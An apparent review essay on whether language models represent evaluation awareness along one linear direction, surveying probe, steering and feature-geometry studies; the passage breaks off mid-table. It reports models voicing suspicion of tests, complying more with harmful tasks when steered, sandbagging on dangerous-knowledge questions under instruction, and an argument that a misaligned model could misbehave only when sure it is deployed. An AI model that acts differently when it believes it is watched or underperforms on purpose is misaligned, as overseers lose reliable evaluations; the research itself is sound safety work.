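Heidari and colleagues followed the direction through training in Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the model at successive stages. The Base version has learned only to continue text. The next three versions come from training on example answers (SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and then on extended reasoning (Think). The directions from these three stages have cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, so they are less than 4 degrees apart. Their cosines with the Base direction are much lower, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

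The probes already separate tests from real use in the Base models, and the separation improves after SFT and then stabilises. This is useful for monitoring a model, because a direction found at one stage should still work at the next.

The direction's stability across training is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems. A difference of means is always one vector, whatever the shape of the feature. If evaluation awareness had two components, the 16 pairs would still produce one fixed mixture of them, which would be stable as long as both components were. Later training may also leave most directions in the model nearly unchanged. Showing that this direction is unusually stable would require comparing its cosines with those for an unrelated contrast, such as formal against informal prompts.

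### A test for non-linear dependence on one number

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the probe predicts when a model's responses mention being tested. They generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and a second model, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a survey of open-weight models in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from agents, also found almost no stated awareness in most of the models.

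The probe scores hardly predicted the judge's scores. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer. Rank correlation detects only relationships that consistently rise or fall, so Heidari and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other and detects dependence of any form. It stayed below 0.04 nats, close to what random directions gave.

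It would be easy to take this as a search for non-linear structure that found none. But the mutual information is between the judge's score and the projection s = w·h, a single number. It can reveal a non-linear relationship between s and the judge's score. It can't reveal anything in the activation h that the projection has already discarded. In symbols, with J for the judge's score,

I(s; J) ≤ I(h; J),

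because s is computed from h, and processing a quantity can't add information about J.

If J is the product xy, the four corners (±1, ±1) from the previous section show that the check can either detect a non-linear relationship or miss it. If the probe's score is x + y, the score is 2 or −2 when J is +1, and 0 when J is −1. The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible value here, so the check detects the relationship. If the probe's score is x alone, J is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the score is, so the mutual information is zero and the check misses it. In both cases, a non-linear probe with access to the whole activation would score perfectly, because x and y together determine J.

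The test has two other limitations. All 1,000 prompts came from MASK, so without ordinary prompts for comparison, the test cannot show how a model separates them from tests. The judge's scores also vary so little that there is not much to predict. For Nemotron, where 99.83% of responses scored 0, the mutual information could not exceed about 0.014 nats even if the probe predicted every score. The result does show that this direction poorly predicts what the models say about being tested. Heidari and colleagues list non-linear probes as future work.

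### Steering what reasoning models say and do

Although the direction didn't predict stated awareness, adding it to the activations produced some statements of awareness. Heidari and colleagues added the direction at a single layer, at strengths up to the average length of an activation. At the most effective layer, the judge's average score rose by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular and included many empty responses. Subtracting the direction did not consistently lower the scores, but they were already close to zero. These interventions were large, and although they changed what the models said about evaluation, they may not have changed the models' other behavior.

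Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, also measured behaviour. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as requests for a phishing email, in which one version mentions a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. Three models, each with about 32 billion parameters, answered the requests. Another model then marked passages where their reasoning suggested a test (for example, that the user might be checking compliance) and, for comparison, passages that dealt only with the task.

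Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the activations over each passage's tokens and trained a linear classifier with two outputs, equivalent to logistic regression, on these averages. Its accuracy on passages from new prompts was 92.7% to 95.4%, depending on the model. These figures are high partly because the passages themselves mention testing. When they used only the last token before QwQ-32B began its response, the accuracy was about 71%, compared with 95% for the average over the passage. So the probe is much better at detecting a suspicion that the model is writing down than at predicting one. The suspicion might form only during the reasoning, or the earlier signal might need a different probe.

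Abdelnabi and Salem steered the model by changing its weights instead of adding a vector to its activations. Each layer contains many small units, and each unit computes the dot product of the current activation with its own weight vector. They found the 800 weight vectors most closely aligned with the probe's "aware" direction and added a multiple of that direction to each. The effect of the edit depends on how far the activation already lies along the direction, so it amplifies or dampens an existing signal, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. The table shows the share of new harmful requests on which the model voiced a suspicion of being tested, and the share of a separate set of harmful tasks, involving real institutions, that it carried out by calling a tool.

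| Model | Measure | Steered away from awareness | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Voices suspicion | 0.8% | 17.7% | 57.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Carries out task | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Voices suspicion | 6.2% | 22.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Carries out task | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Voices suspicion | 0.9% | 11.7% | 27.9% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Carries out task | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

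In all three models, steering along one direction raised and lowered stated suspicion as intended, including on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. The effect on behaviour differed between models. Steering towards awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more willing to carry out harmful tasks, perhaps because a test has no real victims. Steering away from awareness more than doubled Qwen3's compliance, which Abdelnabi and Salem take as a sign that suspicion of being tested had made the model less compliant.

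These differences don't count against a single direction, because two models can represent awareness of being tested in the same way and respond to it differently. But the edits away from awareness could be up to five times as strong as those towards it, so they may also have weakened Qwen3's refusals for reasons unrelated to testing. On HarmBench and the original requests, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models complied.

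### Models trained to reveal their awareness

Harmful compliance depends on many things besides evaluation awareness, so it is a poor measure of whether steering has worked. Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to show its awareness through a harmless habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as writing type hints when it is being evaluated and leaving them out in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The model treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering it towards deployment along the average difference from the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues later reused reduced its use of type hints.

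This is better evidence than a change in what a model says, because the steering vector came from prompts about users and evaluators, while the outcome was a coding habit. Something the model represents about its situation must connect the two. But the researchers trained the habit into the model, which may have learned to connect it to an especially simple internal signal. The experiment shows that one direction can control a behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness, but naturally occurring behaviour may not depend on it in the same way.

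Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), used models of this kind to study unverbalised awareness. They resampled parts of the model's reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. A model based on Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones, and for a smaller model based on Qwen3.5 the difference was 65.3 points. When applied to the responses, linear probes trained only on prompts unrelated to coding still distinguished the two contexts, with AUROCs of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5.

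For Nemotron, the probes are unlikely to have simply been detecting the type hints. If responses with type hints are 7 percentage points more common in one class than in the other, the presence of type hints alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.54. For Qwen3.5, the same calculation gives about 0.83, which is higher than the probe's 0.71, so that result is weaker evidence. The Nemotron result is among the best evidence for the one-direction view, because the training and test material differ and the model's words don't reveal the class.

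For a harder test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign's presence or absence labels each prompt and depends on ordinary features of test questions instead of a trained trigger. They then steered this model along the direction computed from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs at each of six layers.

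On HarmBench, the model included the sign in 5.0% of its answers without steering, 40.8% when steered towards evaluation and 0.2% when steered towards deployment. On WildChat, the figures were 14.8%, 37.5% and 0.9%. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, steering towards deployment lowered the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Telling the model in one sentence of the system prompt that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%.

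The same direction failed as a detector. At the last position before the model starts to reason, its AUROC for predicting the sign was 0.477 on WildChat, and 0.494 and 0.443 on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness. It reached 0.931 on BBH, but there the first word of the prompt predicts the sign almost perfectly. A direction can steer well but detect poorly because writing a feature and reading it can require different vectors, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". The best of the ten linear probes was a difference of means taken from reasoning that mentions evaluation, with a median AUROC of 0.661 over the four datasets. Training a classifier on the same kind of reasoning did not help at this position, and one such classifier had a median of 0.477. The advantage that logistic regression had in the Gemma models is therefore not general.

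Another result counts against a single axis running from tests to deployment. Telling the model that it was deployed had far less effect than telling it that it was not being evaluated. On BBH, the first statement lowered the rate of the sign only from 63.2% to 61.0%, and the second lowered it to 0.9%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can also be under evaluation. If the model represents deployment and evaluation separately, a probe trained to distinguish "real user" from "AI evaluator" mixes the two, though the mixture would still be linear.

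### When steering fails

Nguyen and colleagues' own attempt at steering is the main counter-evidence. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It answered 58.6% correctly. With a system prompt that told it to underperform, its accuracy fell to 15.6%. They measured how much of the lost 43 points each intervention recovered:

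recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points of accuracy, at every strength tested. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%. Adding a few sentences to the prompt recovered 83%. These sentences said that the model was now deployed, was not being evaluated and didn't have to worry about being shut down.

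The 25% recovery is close to what random guessing would achieve. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 25%, which counts as a recovery of 22%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. An intervention that merely disrupts the model's attempt to pick wrong answers could do as well, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the features may only have added noise. So the comparison doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder found a better representation of evaluation awareness than the probes did.

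Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of evaluation awareness to sandbag on these questions. This is plausible because the system prompt includes both a statement that the model is being evaluated and an explicit instruction to get as many answers wrong as possible, which a model can follow whatever it represents about tests. The added sentences contradict the reason the system prompt gives for underperforming, which may explain their success as much as any change in evaluation awareness does. The steering may also have been too weak. Nguyen and colleagues used multipliers of 0.5 and 1.0, and if they applied these to a vector of length one, their steering could have been far weaker than that of Heidari and colleagues, who scaled theirs to the length of a typical activation.

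Steering can therefore fail for at least three reasons that are compatible with a linear representation: the behaviour doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, the direction can be used to detect evaluation awareness but not to change it, or the steering is too weak or applied at the wrong layer. A failure does count against the stronger claim that this direction controls this behaviour. It would count against linearity only if the behaviour were known to depend on evaluation awareness, steering still failed after a reasonable search over layers and strengths, and a non-linear intervention succeeded. The type-hint models would be suitable for this test, and linear steering works on them.

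Successful steering doesn't show that the feature has only one dimension. Pushing along one vector can have an effect even if the feature has several components, and some vectors work for reasons unrelated to what they supposedly represent. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites an experiment by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors suppressed evaluation awareness as well as dedicated ones did. Zhuang and Aranguri also found that Hua and colleagues' vector changes the kind of evaluation awareness as well as the amount. They steered Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests and examined the responses that mentioned a test. Steering towards evaluation raised the share of these that mentioned only a test of capabilities from 28.9% to 57.0%, and lowered the share that mentioned only a test of safety from 43.9% to 19.4%.

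If the vector only increased a single quantity, we would expect the two kinds of suspicion to grow roughly together. But steering also changes which responses mention a test at all, so Zhuang and Aranguri can't tell whether it changed one kind of suspicion into the other or added new suspicions that were mostly about capabilities.

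## The case from other features that are not one-dimensional

Nguyen and colleagues doubted that evaluation awareness is a single direction because language models store some other features in more than one dimension, and may store evaluation awareness that way too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The strength of the analogy depends on whether the reason the days form a circle also applies to the difference between tests and real use.

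### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude planes that merely hold two unrelated things. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a vector of d numbers, and they say that the feature is active on that set. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

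- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that on a share w of the inputs b is fixed at zero, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed and only one breed active at a time.

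A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are never independent. No straight line contains more than two of the points, so the feature isn't a mixture either.

Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a matter of degree. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all the ways of splitting the feature f:

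S(f) = min I(a; b)

The test for a two-dimensional feature uses 1,000 rotations, sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid for each one, and keeps the lowest estimate. A value near zero means the feature is separable.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v sets the angle of the band and the constant c sets its position. The band's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line, and the paper uses ε = 0.1. A high mixture index means many of the points lie close to one line, as they would if the feature were a mixture. An irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

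### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates without choosing a concept in advance. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many dictionary directions, each covering a short arc. Two directions would be enough to span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the training penalty discourages. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should put them in one cluster. Engels and colleagues rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone, projected them onto pairs of principal components, and computed the two indices.

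Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions in GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combines the two indices. The circles for days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B, a newer open model. The word "winter" lay between December and January, so the circle can also represent values between the months. But the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters by hand and found no other clearly irreducible feature.

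They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their search missed them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that the search missed some. Dictionary directions that together cover a curved feature need not be similar to one another, so Bhalla, Fel and colleagues grouped directions by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered known curved features and some new ones. The short list of multi-dimensional features found in GPT-2 and Mistral is therefore weak evidence that most features have one dimension.

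### Calendar arithmetic

A circle in a plot might play no part in what a model does. To check, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of seven days and seven durations, and the same for twelve months and twelve durations. The models answered this many correctly:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
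| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Engels and colleagues then changed the starting day in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the activation at the token that names the day, reduced it to its top five principal components, and fitted two weighted sums of those components that place day number α at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane defined by the two sums to its average over all the prompts, so that only the position on the circle could identify the day in that activation.

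They did this for every question and every possible replacement, for a total of 294 edits for days and 1,584 for months. They measured the effect as the logit (the raw score the model gives a possible next token) of the original answer minus the logit of the correct answer for the new day. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components.

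Edits in the plane that the clustering had found in Mistral also worked. At layer 8, they moved the average logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for edits in a plane fitted to the task's own activations. At layer 6, the same two layer-8 planes gave −2.32 for the clustered plane and 0.03 for the fitted one. The clustered plane, which came from the autoencoder, is therefore not an artefact of fitting a circle to seven days.

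Finally, they moved Mistral's activation to points on a grid inside and outside the circle. The model's answer followed the point's angle, which depends on both of the point's coordinates. So for this task, the model uses both dimensions to work out the answer.

### Flat subspaces and storage by magnitude

None of this requires a non-linear probe. The "circular probe" in these experiments is two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, set off a discussion about whether "multi-dimensional" and "non-linear" mean the same thing. In the final version, Engels and colleagues agree that they do not. Their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Nguyen and colleagues' phrase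 "one-dimensionally linear" comes from the revised title. The work they cite supports looking for more directions, but it isn't evidence for their further suggestion of non-linear probes.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for that suggestion. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, then repeat them in order.

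The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and record its position by the length of the vector. Suppose the lengths for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence C, A, B then becomes the state c + 0.1a + 0.01b, where a, b and c are the vectors for the symbols. The network outputs C because c dominates the sum, receives C back as its next input, and subtracts c. Now 0.1a dominates, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Every position shares the same subspace, so no projection isolates the second symbol. Making a vector longer also changes the symbol's position instead of its strength, which violates Olah's definition of linearity.

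To confirm this, they tried to swap one symbol for another by editing the state in different ways. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence, for networks with states of 64 to 1,024 numbers:

| What the edit assumes | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate flat subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A separate flat subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
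| Position stored as magnitude | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The smallest network in the table can't hold a separate direction for each of the roughly 300 combinations of symbol and position, so it reuses 30 directions at different lengths. Networks with enough room store each position linearly, but the magnitude edit still works on them 94% to 95% of the time. On the largest network, a linear edit works at least as well. So a successful non-linear edit doesn't prove that a network stores something non-linearly.

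Csordás and colleagues also trained probes on the networks with 64 numbers. Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary neural-network probe that predicted all the positions at once could recover the sequence. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. If a language model stored evaluation awareness like this, replacing a linear probe with a small neural network might make no difference, because the probe would also need the right procedure.

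But we have little reason to expect a model to store evaluation awareness this way. An onion suits a list that the network will read out in order, and a suspicion of being tested isn't one. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, but they point out that a language model also has to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, the same constraint that produced onions in the small networks.

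### Curved features in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have found many features in large language models that lie on curves or curved surfaces, which they call feature manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough example. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although its input consists only of tokens.

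A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not represent the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. Replacing only the activation's position within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe can therefore be very accurate even when the feature it predicts is represented along a curve through several dimensions.

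Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, the model has to distinguish 41 characters from 42 and also 141 from 142, and doing this along a single direction would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts. Second, an attention head detects that a line of text is nearly full by rotating the curve for the count until it aligns with the curve for the line's width, and rotation requires more than one dimension.

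The line-breaking task ends in a yes/no decision, like deciding whether a prompt is a test or real use. The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Such a boundary, fitted to average activations in three dimensions, predicts line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Although both quantities lie on curves, the model arranges them so that a linear readout gives the decision.

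Beliefs are a closer parallel to evaluation awareness than character counts are. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution, so it had inferred the mean and the spread. The activations moved along one curve as the true mean went from 300 to 700, and along a different curve as the spread changed.

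Linear probes could still identify which of nine means was in use, with accuracy of 0.87 at the earliest layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means, and its accuracy fell with distance. If suspicion of being tested lay on a curve like this, a probe trained on direct questions about evaluation might fit one stretch of the curve and misjudge prompts elsewhere on it. The solution would be to train on a wider range of prompts or to use several linear probes, as Sarfati and colleagues do.

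Curvature had a clearer effect on steering. Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700, which should have moved the model's estimate of the mean to 500. This straight path left the curve, and the model predicted numbers with far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. Bhalla and colleagues similarly moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along curves for days, colours and temperatures, and the model's answers changed smoothly.

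The curve matters less when the target is one of the known values. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a more recent study of weekdays, steers along a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. Moving from one day to another then means adding the difference between their averages, which is ordinary linear steering. Only the positions between days depend on the curve's shape. Similarly, adding a difference of means could move a model from "real use" to "test" regardless of what lies between them, but adding half of that difference might produce a state the model never enters by itself.

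### Does evaluation awareness resemble a weekday?

Days and months lie on circles because of how people write about them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur near each other in text depends only on the interval between them, with December as close to January as March is to April. The paper proves that this symmetry produces a circle in simple models of word meaning, and its predictions also match large language models. GPT-2 can hardly do calendar arithmetic, and the symmetry would explain why it still has the circles that more capable models use.

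"Testing" and "deployment" do not form such a cycle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and finds that circles arise when the symmetry is cyclic. With only two values, the only possible symmetry is swapping them, and the theory then gives a single axis with one value at each end, although two points always lie on a line regardless of the theory.

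A plain two-way distinction is also reducible by both of the indices that Engels and colleagues use. Suppose the activations form two tight clumps of equal size, one for tests and one for real use, with the same bell-shaped scatter around each. Position along the line through both clumps is independent of position across it, so the feature is separable. A narrow band can also cover one whole clump, which makes the mixture index at least 50%, compared with about 22% for an evenly filled circle.

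The analogy works better if evaluation awareness is more than a yes-or-no distinction. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models place similar values of a feature close together, so a feature with a continuous range of values would form a curve or a surface. Evaluation awareness could have such a range if the model's belief that it is being tested comes in degrees and interacts with its belief about who is watching.

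For example, let u be the strength of the suspicion, from 0 to 1, and let v describe the suspected observer, ranging from someone measuring skill to someone looking for misconduct. Without suspicion there is no suspected observer, so v must be 0 when u is 0. As suspicion grows, v can range more widely, from −u to u. If prompts cover all the allowed combinations of u and v, the points fill a triangle. This feature is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent (independent coordinates would fill a rectangle) and no line contains a large share of the points. If the model represented only two kinds of observer, the points would lie along two rays from the corner, and the feature would be a mixture of two one-dimensional features.

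Uncertainty could also add a dimension. In experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, when the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model passed through a state of high uncertainty and took about 300 tokens to settle. If a model is uncertain whether it is in a test, its activations might likewise lie off the line between "surely a test" and "surely real use", so that the three states form an arc.

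In both examples, a linear probe can still tell strong suspicion from none. In the triangle, u is a coordinate, so projecting onto it ranks the prompts perfectly by suspicion. On a shallow arc, projecting onto the direction from one end to the other does the same. A linear probe can therefore work even when a feature is irreducible. It can also fail on a reducible feature, such as the four corners (±1, ±1) labeled by the product of their coordinates. The corners are reducible because the two coordinates can be separated, but no linear probe can predict the product from them.

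Nobody appears to have applied the irreducibility tests to evaluation awareness. Nguyen and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues built their probes from differences of means, which can't show how many dimensions a feature has. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports how well a linear probe separates the two classes in each of 35 models, with a best AUROC of 0.86. Like the R² of 0.985 for character counts, these scores don't measure the number of dimensions.

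The tests would also be hard to run on the usual datasets because they are too small. With the 400 items of SAD stages_oversight, most of the 1,600 cells in the 40-by-40 grid would be empty, and cells left empty by chance would look like dependence between the two coordinates. For 400 points with independent, normally distributed coordinates, the estimated mutual information at a given rotation would be about 1.4 bits, even though the true value is zero. Engels and colleagues count anything below 0.5 bits as small, so a separable feature would seem irreducible.

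The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. A dataset of only obvious benchmark questions and obvious chats could produce two clusters even in a model with a finely graded belief about whether it is being tested, because the dataset contains no intermediate cases. A fair test would need thousands of prompts that range from plainly artificial to plainly real and that vary who appears to be observing independently of how test-like the prompts are.

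## The case that evaluation awareness is several signals

Evaluation awareness could need several directions even if no part of it is irreducibly multidimensional, as the circle of weekdays is. The label "test" covers exam questions, staged temptations, fictional scenarios and monitored work, and a model may represent these differently. A probe trained on "test" against "deployment" would then return a mixture of signals. If each signal is linear, several linear probes would recover the distinctions that a single score loses. Most of the evidence for this view comes from what models write and do rather than from their activations.

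### Deployment can also be evaluation

Deployed models are evaluated too, so "test" and "deployment" are not opposites. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reports that its o3 model reasoned more and more about grading, reward and oversight over the course of training. The model used words such as "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify logs, it speculated about how "the evaluation" might score its answer and about what "the training environment" might look for. OpenAI's researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test, in training, or in neither.

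Models also reason like this with real users. Manual review confirmed this in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The models showed no awareness of being deployed in any of the confirmed cases.

Two of OpenAI's measurements suggest that evaluation awareness has parts that can change separately. During part of o3's training, the share of responses to alignment tests that voiced suspicion of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, although reasoning about grading and oversight in general increased on both kinds of test. OpenAI also told the model that it was being evaluated in two versions of a question-answering task. A high score would block the model's deployment in the first version, and a low score would block it in the second. Stated awareness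 increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. The model had the same information about being tested in both versions, so its statements also depended on whether that information was useful.

The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that recognising real use matters more than recognising tests. A misaligned model could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that it was deployed, so it would never have to recognise a test. Another version of the essay, *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, states this in probabilities. A model becomes sure that it is being evaluated when it sees something, x, that would almost never occur in deployment (P(x | deployment) ≈ 0), and sure that it is deployed when x would almost never occur in an evaluation (P(x | evaluation) ≈ 0).

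If evaluation and deployment exclude each other, these are the two ends of one scale. With E for evaluation and D for deployment, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(E | x) / P(D | x)] = log [P(x | E) / P(x | D)] + log [P(E) / P(D)].

The left-hand side is a single number, which a model could store along a single direction. But one number is not enough if a conversation can be both. Suppose a model writes "someone is evaluating this" along a unit vector e and "a real user will read this" along a perpendicular unit vector d. A difference-of-means probe trained on benchmark questions and private chats has the direction e − d, which gives these scores before scaling:

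| Situation | Activation | Score along e − d |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question before release | e | 1 |
| Private chat with a user | d | −1 |
| Real conversation that someone also grades | e + d | 0 |
| Text that suggests neither | 0 | 0 |

The probe cannot distinguish a graded conversation from text that suggests neither evaluation nor use. Two linear probes, one along e and one along d, distinguish all four cases. Having two separate directions would also explain why telling the model trained by Donnelly and colleagues that it was deployed did little to stop it from marking prompts as evaluations.

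However, more probes cannot fix every problem with the boundary. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test new models on simulated deployment, and the rates of evaluation awareness they estimate are much closer to those in real traffic than the rates from traditional evaluations. A simulated conversation is a test, but it may contain nothing that a model could recognise as one. A probe that scores it as real use may be measuring the model correctly, even though this counts as an error under the official label.

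### Linear probes with several outputs

There are two simple ways to give a linear probe several outputs. A multi-class probe has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, such as "capability test", "safety test" and "real use". It turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

The log-odds between classes j and k are (w_j − w_k)·h + b_j − b_k, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The weight vectors affect the probe's predictions only through their differences. A probe with K classes therefore uses at most K − 1 independent directions, which is two for the three classes above.

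A multi-class probe assumes that each prompt belongs to exactly one class. But a prompt can have several properties at once, such as someone grading the response, a real user reading it, and the task concerning safety. Training a separate yes/no probe for each property makes more sense in that case. Both designs need training prompts labelled for the separate properties. The SAD stages_oversight items are labelled only "testing" or "deployment", so a probe trained on these labels alone cannot learn to distinguish kinds of test.

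### Exam questions and suspicious requests

Donnelly and colleagues did use finer labels. Before they trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark evaluations with a section sign, a second model searched its reasoning for two kinds of stated awareness. "Test-question" awareness means that the model recognises a prompt as an exam-style question. "Intent" awareness means that it suspects the request is meant to evaluate it. The table shows how often each occurred on five of their datasets:

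| Dataset | Kind | Test-question awareness | Intent awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Capability | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| MMLU | Capability | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench with jailbreaks | Safety | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat | Real conversations | 7.5% | 9.5% |

After training, the section sign tracked the original model's test-question awareness but not its intent awareness. Across 3,176 prompts, the rank correlations were 0.42 and −0.09, respectively. If statements of both kinds of awareness reflected the strength of one suspicion, we would expect the sign to become more common with both. But the training may have caused some of this difference. The researchers kept only the test examples on which the model already produced the sign, which may have tied the sign more closely to exam-like formats.

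They also trained separate linear probes for test-question awareness, intent awareness and awareness of either kind. At the start of the model's reasoning, the best test-question probe predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.641 over four datasets, compared with 0.609 for the corresponding probe for either kind. One position earlier, the probe for either kind did best. Dividing awareness into two kinds therefore made little difference. Several linear probes may be needed here, but none of these was reliable.

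### Tests of ability and tests of restraint

Zhuang and Aranguri draw a related distinction within safety testing. A model's awareness is capability-flavoured if its reasoning says that the user is testing what it can do, such as following complex instructions. It is safety-flavoured if the reasoning says that the user is testing what it will refuse to do. They generated 500 unsteered responses from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful requests in their steering experiment, which often elicit such remarks. Apart from the 2.4% of responses that were too short to grade, the results were:

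| Awareness stated in the reasoning | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
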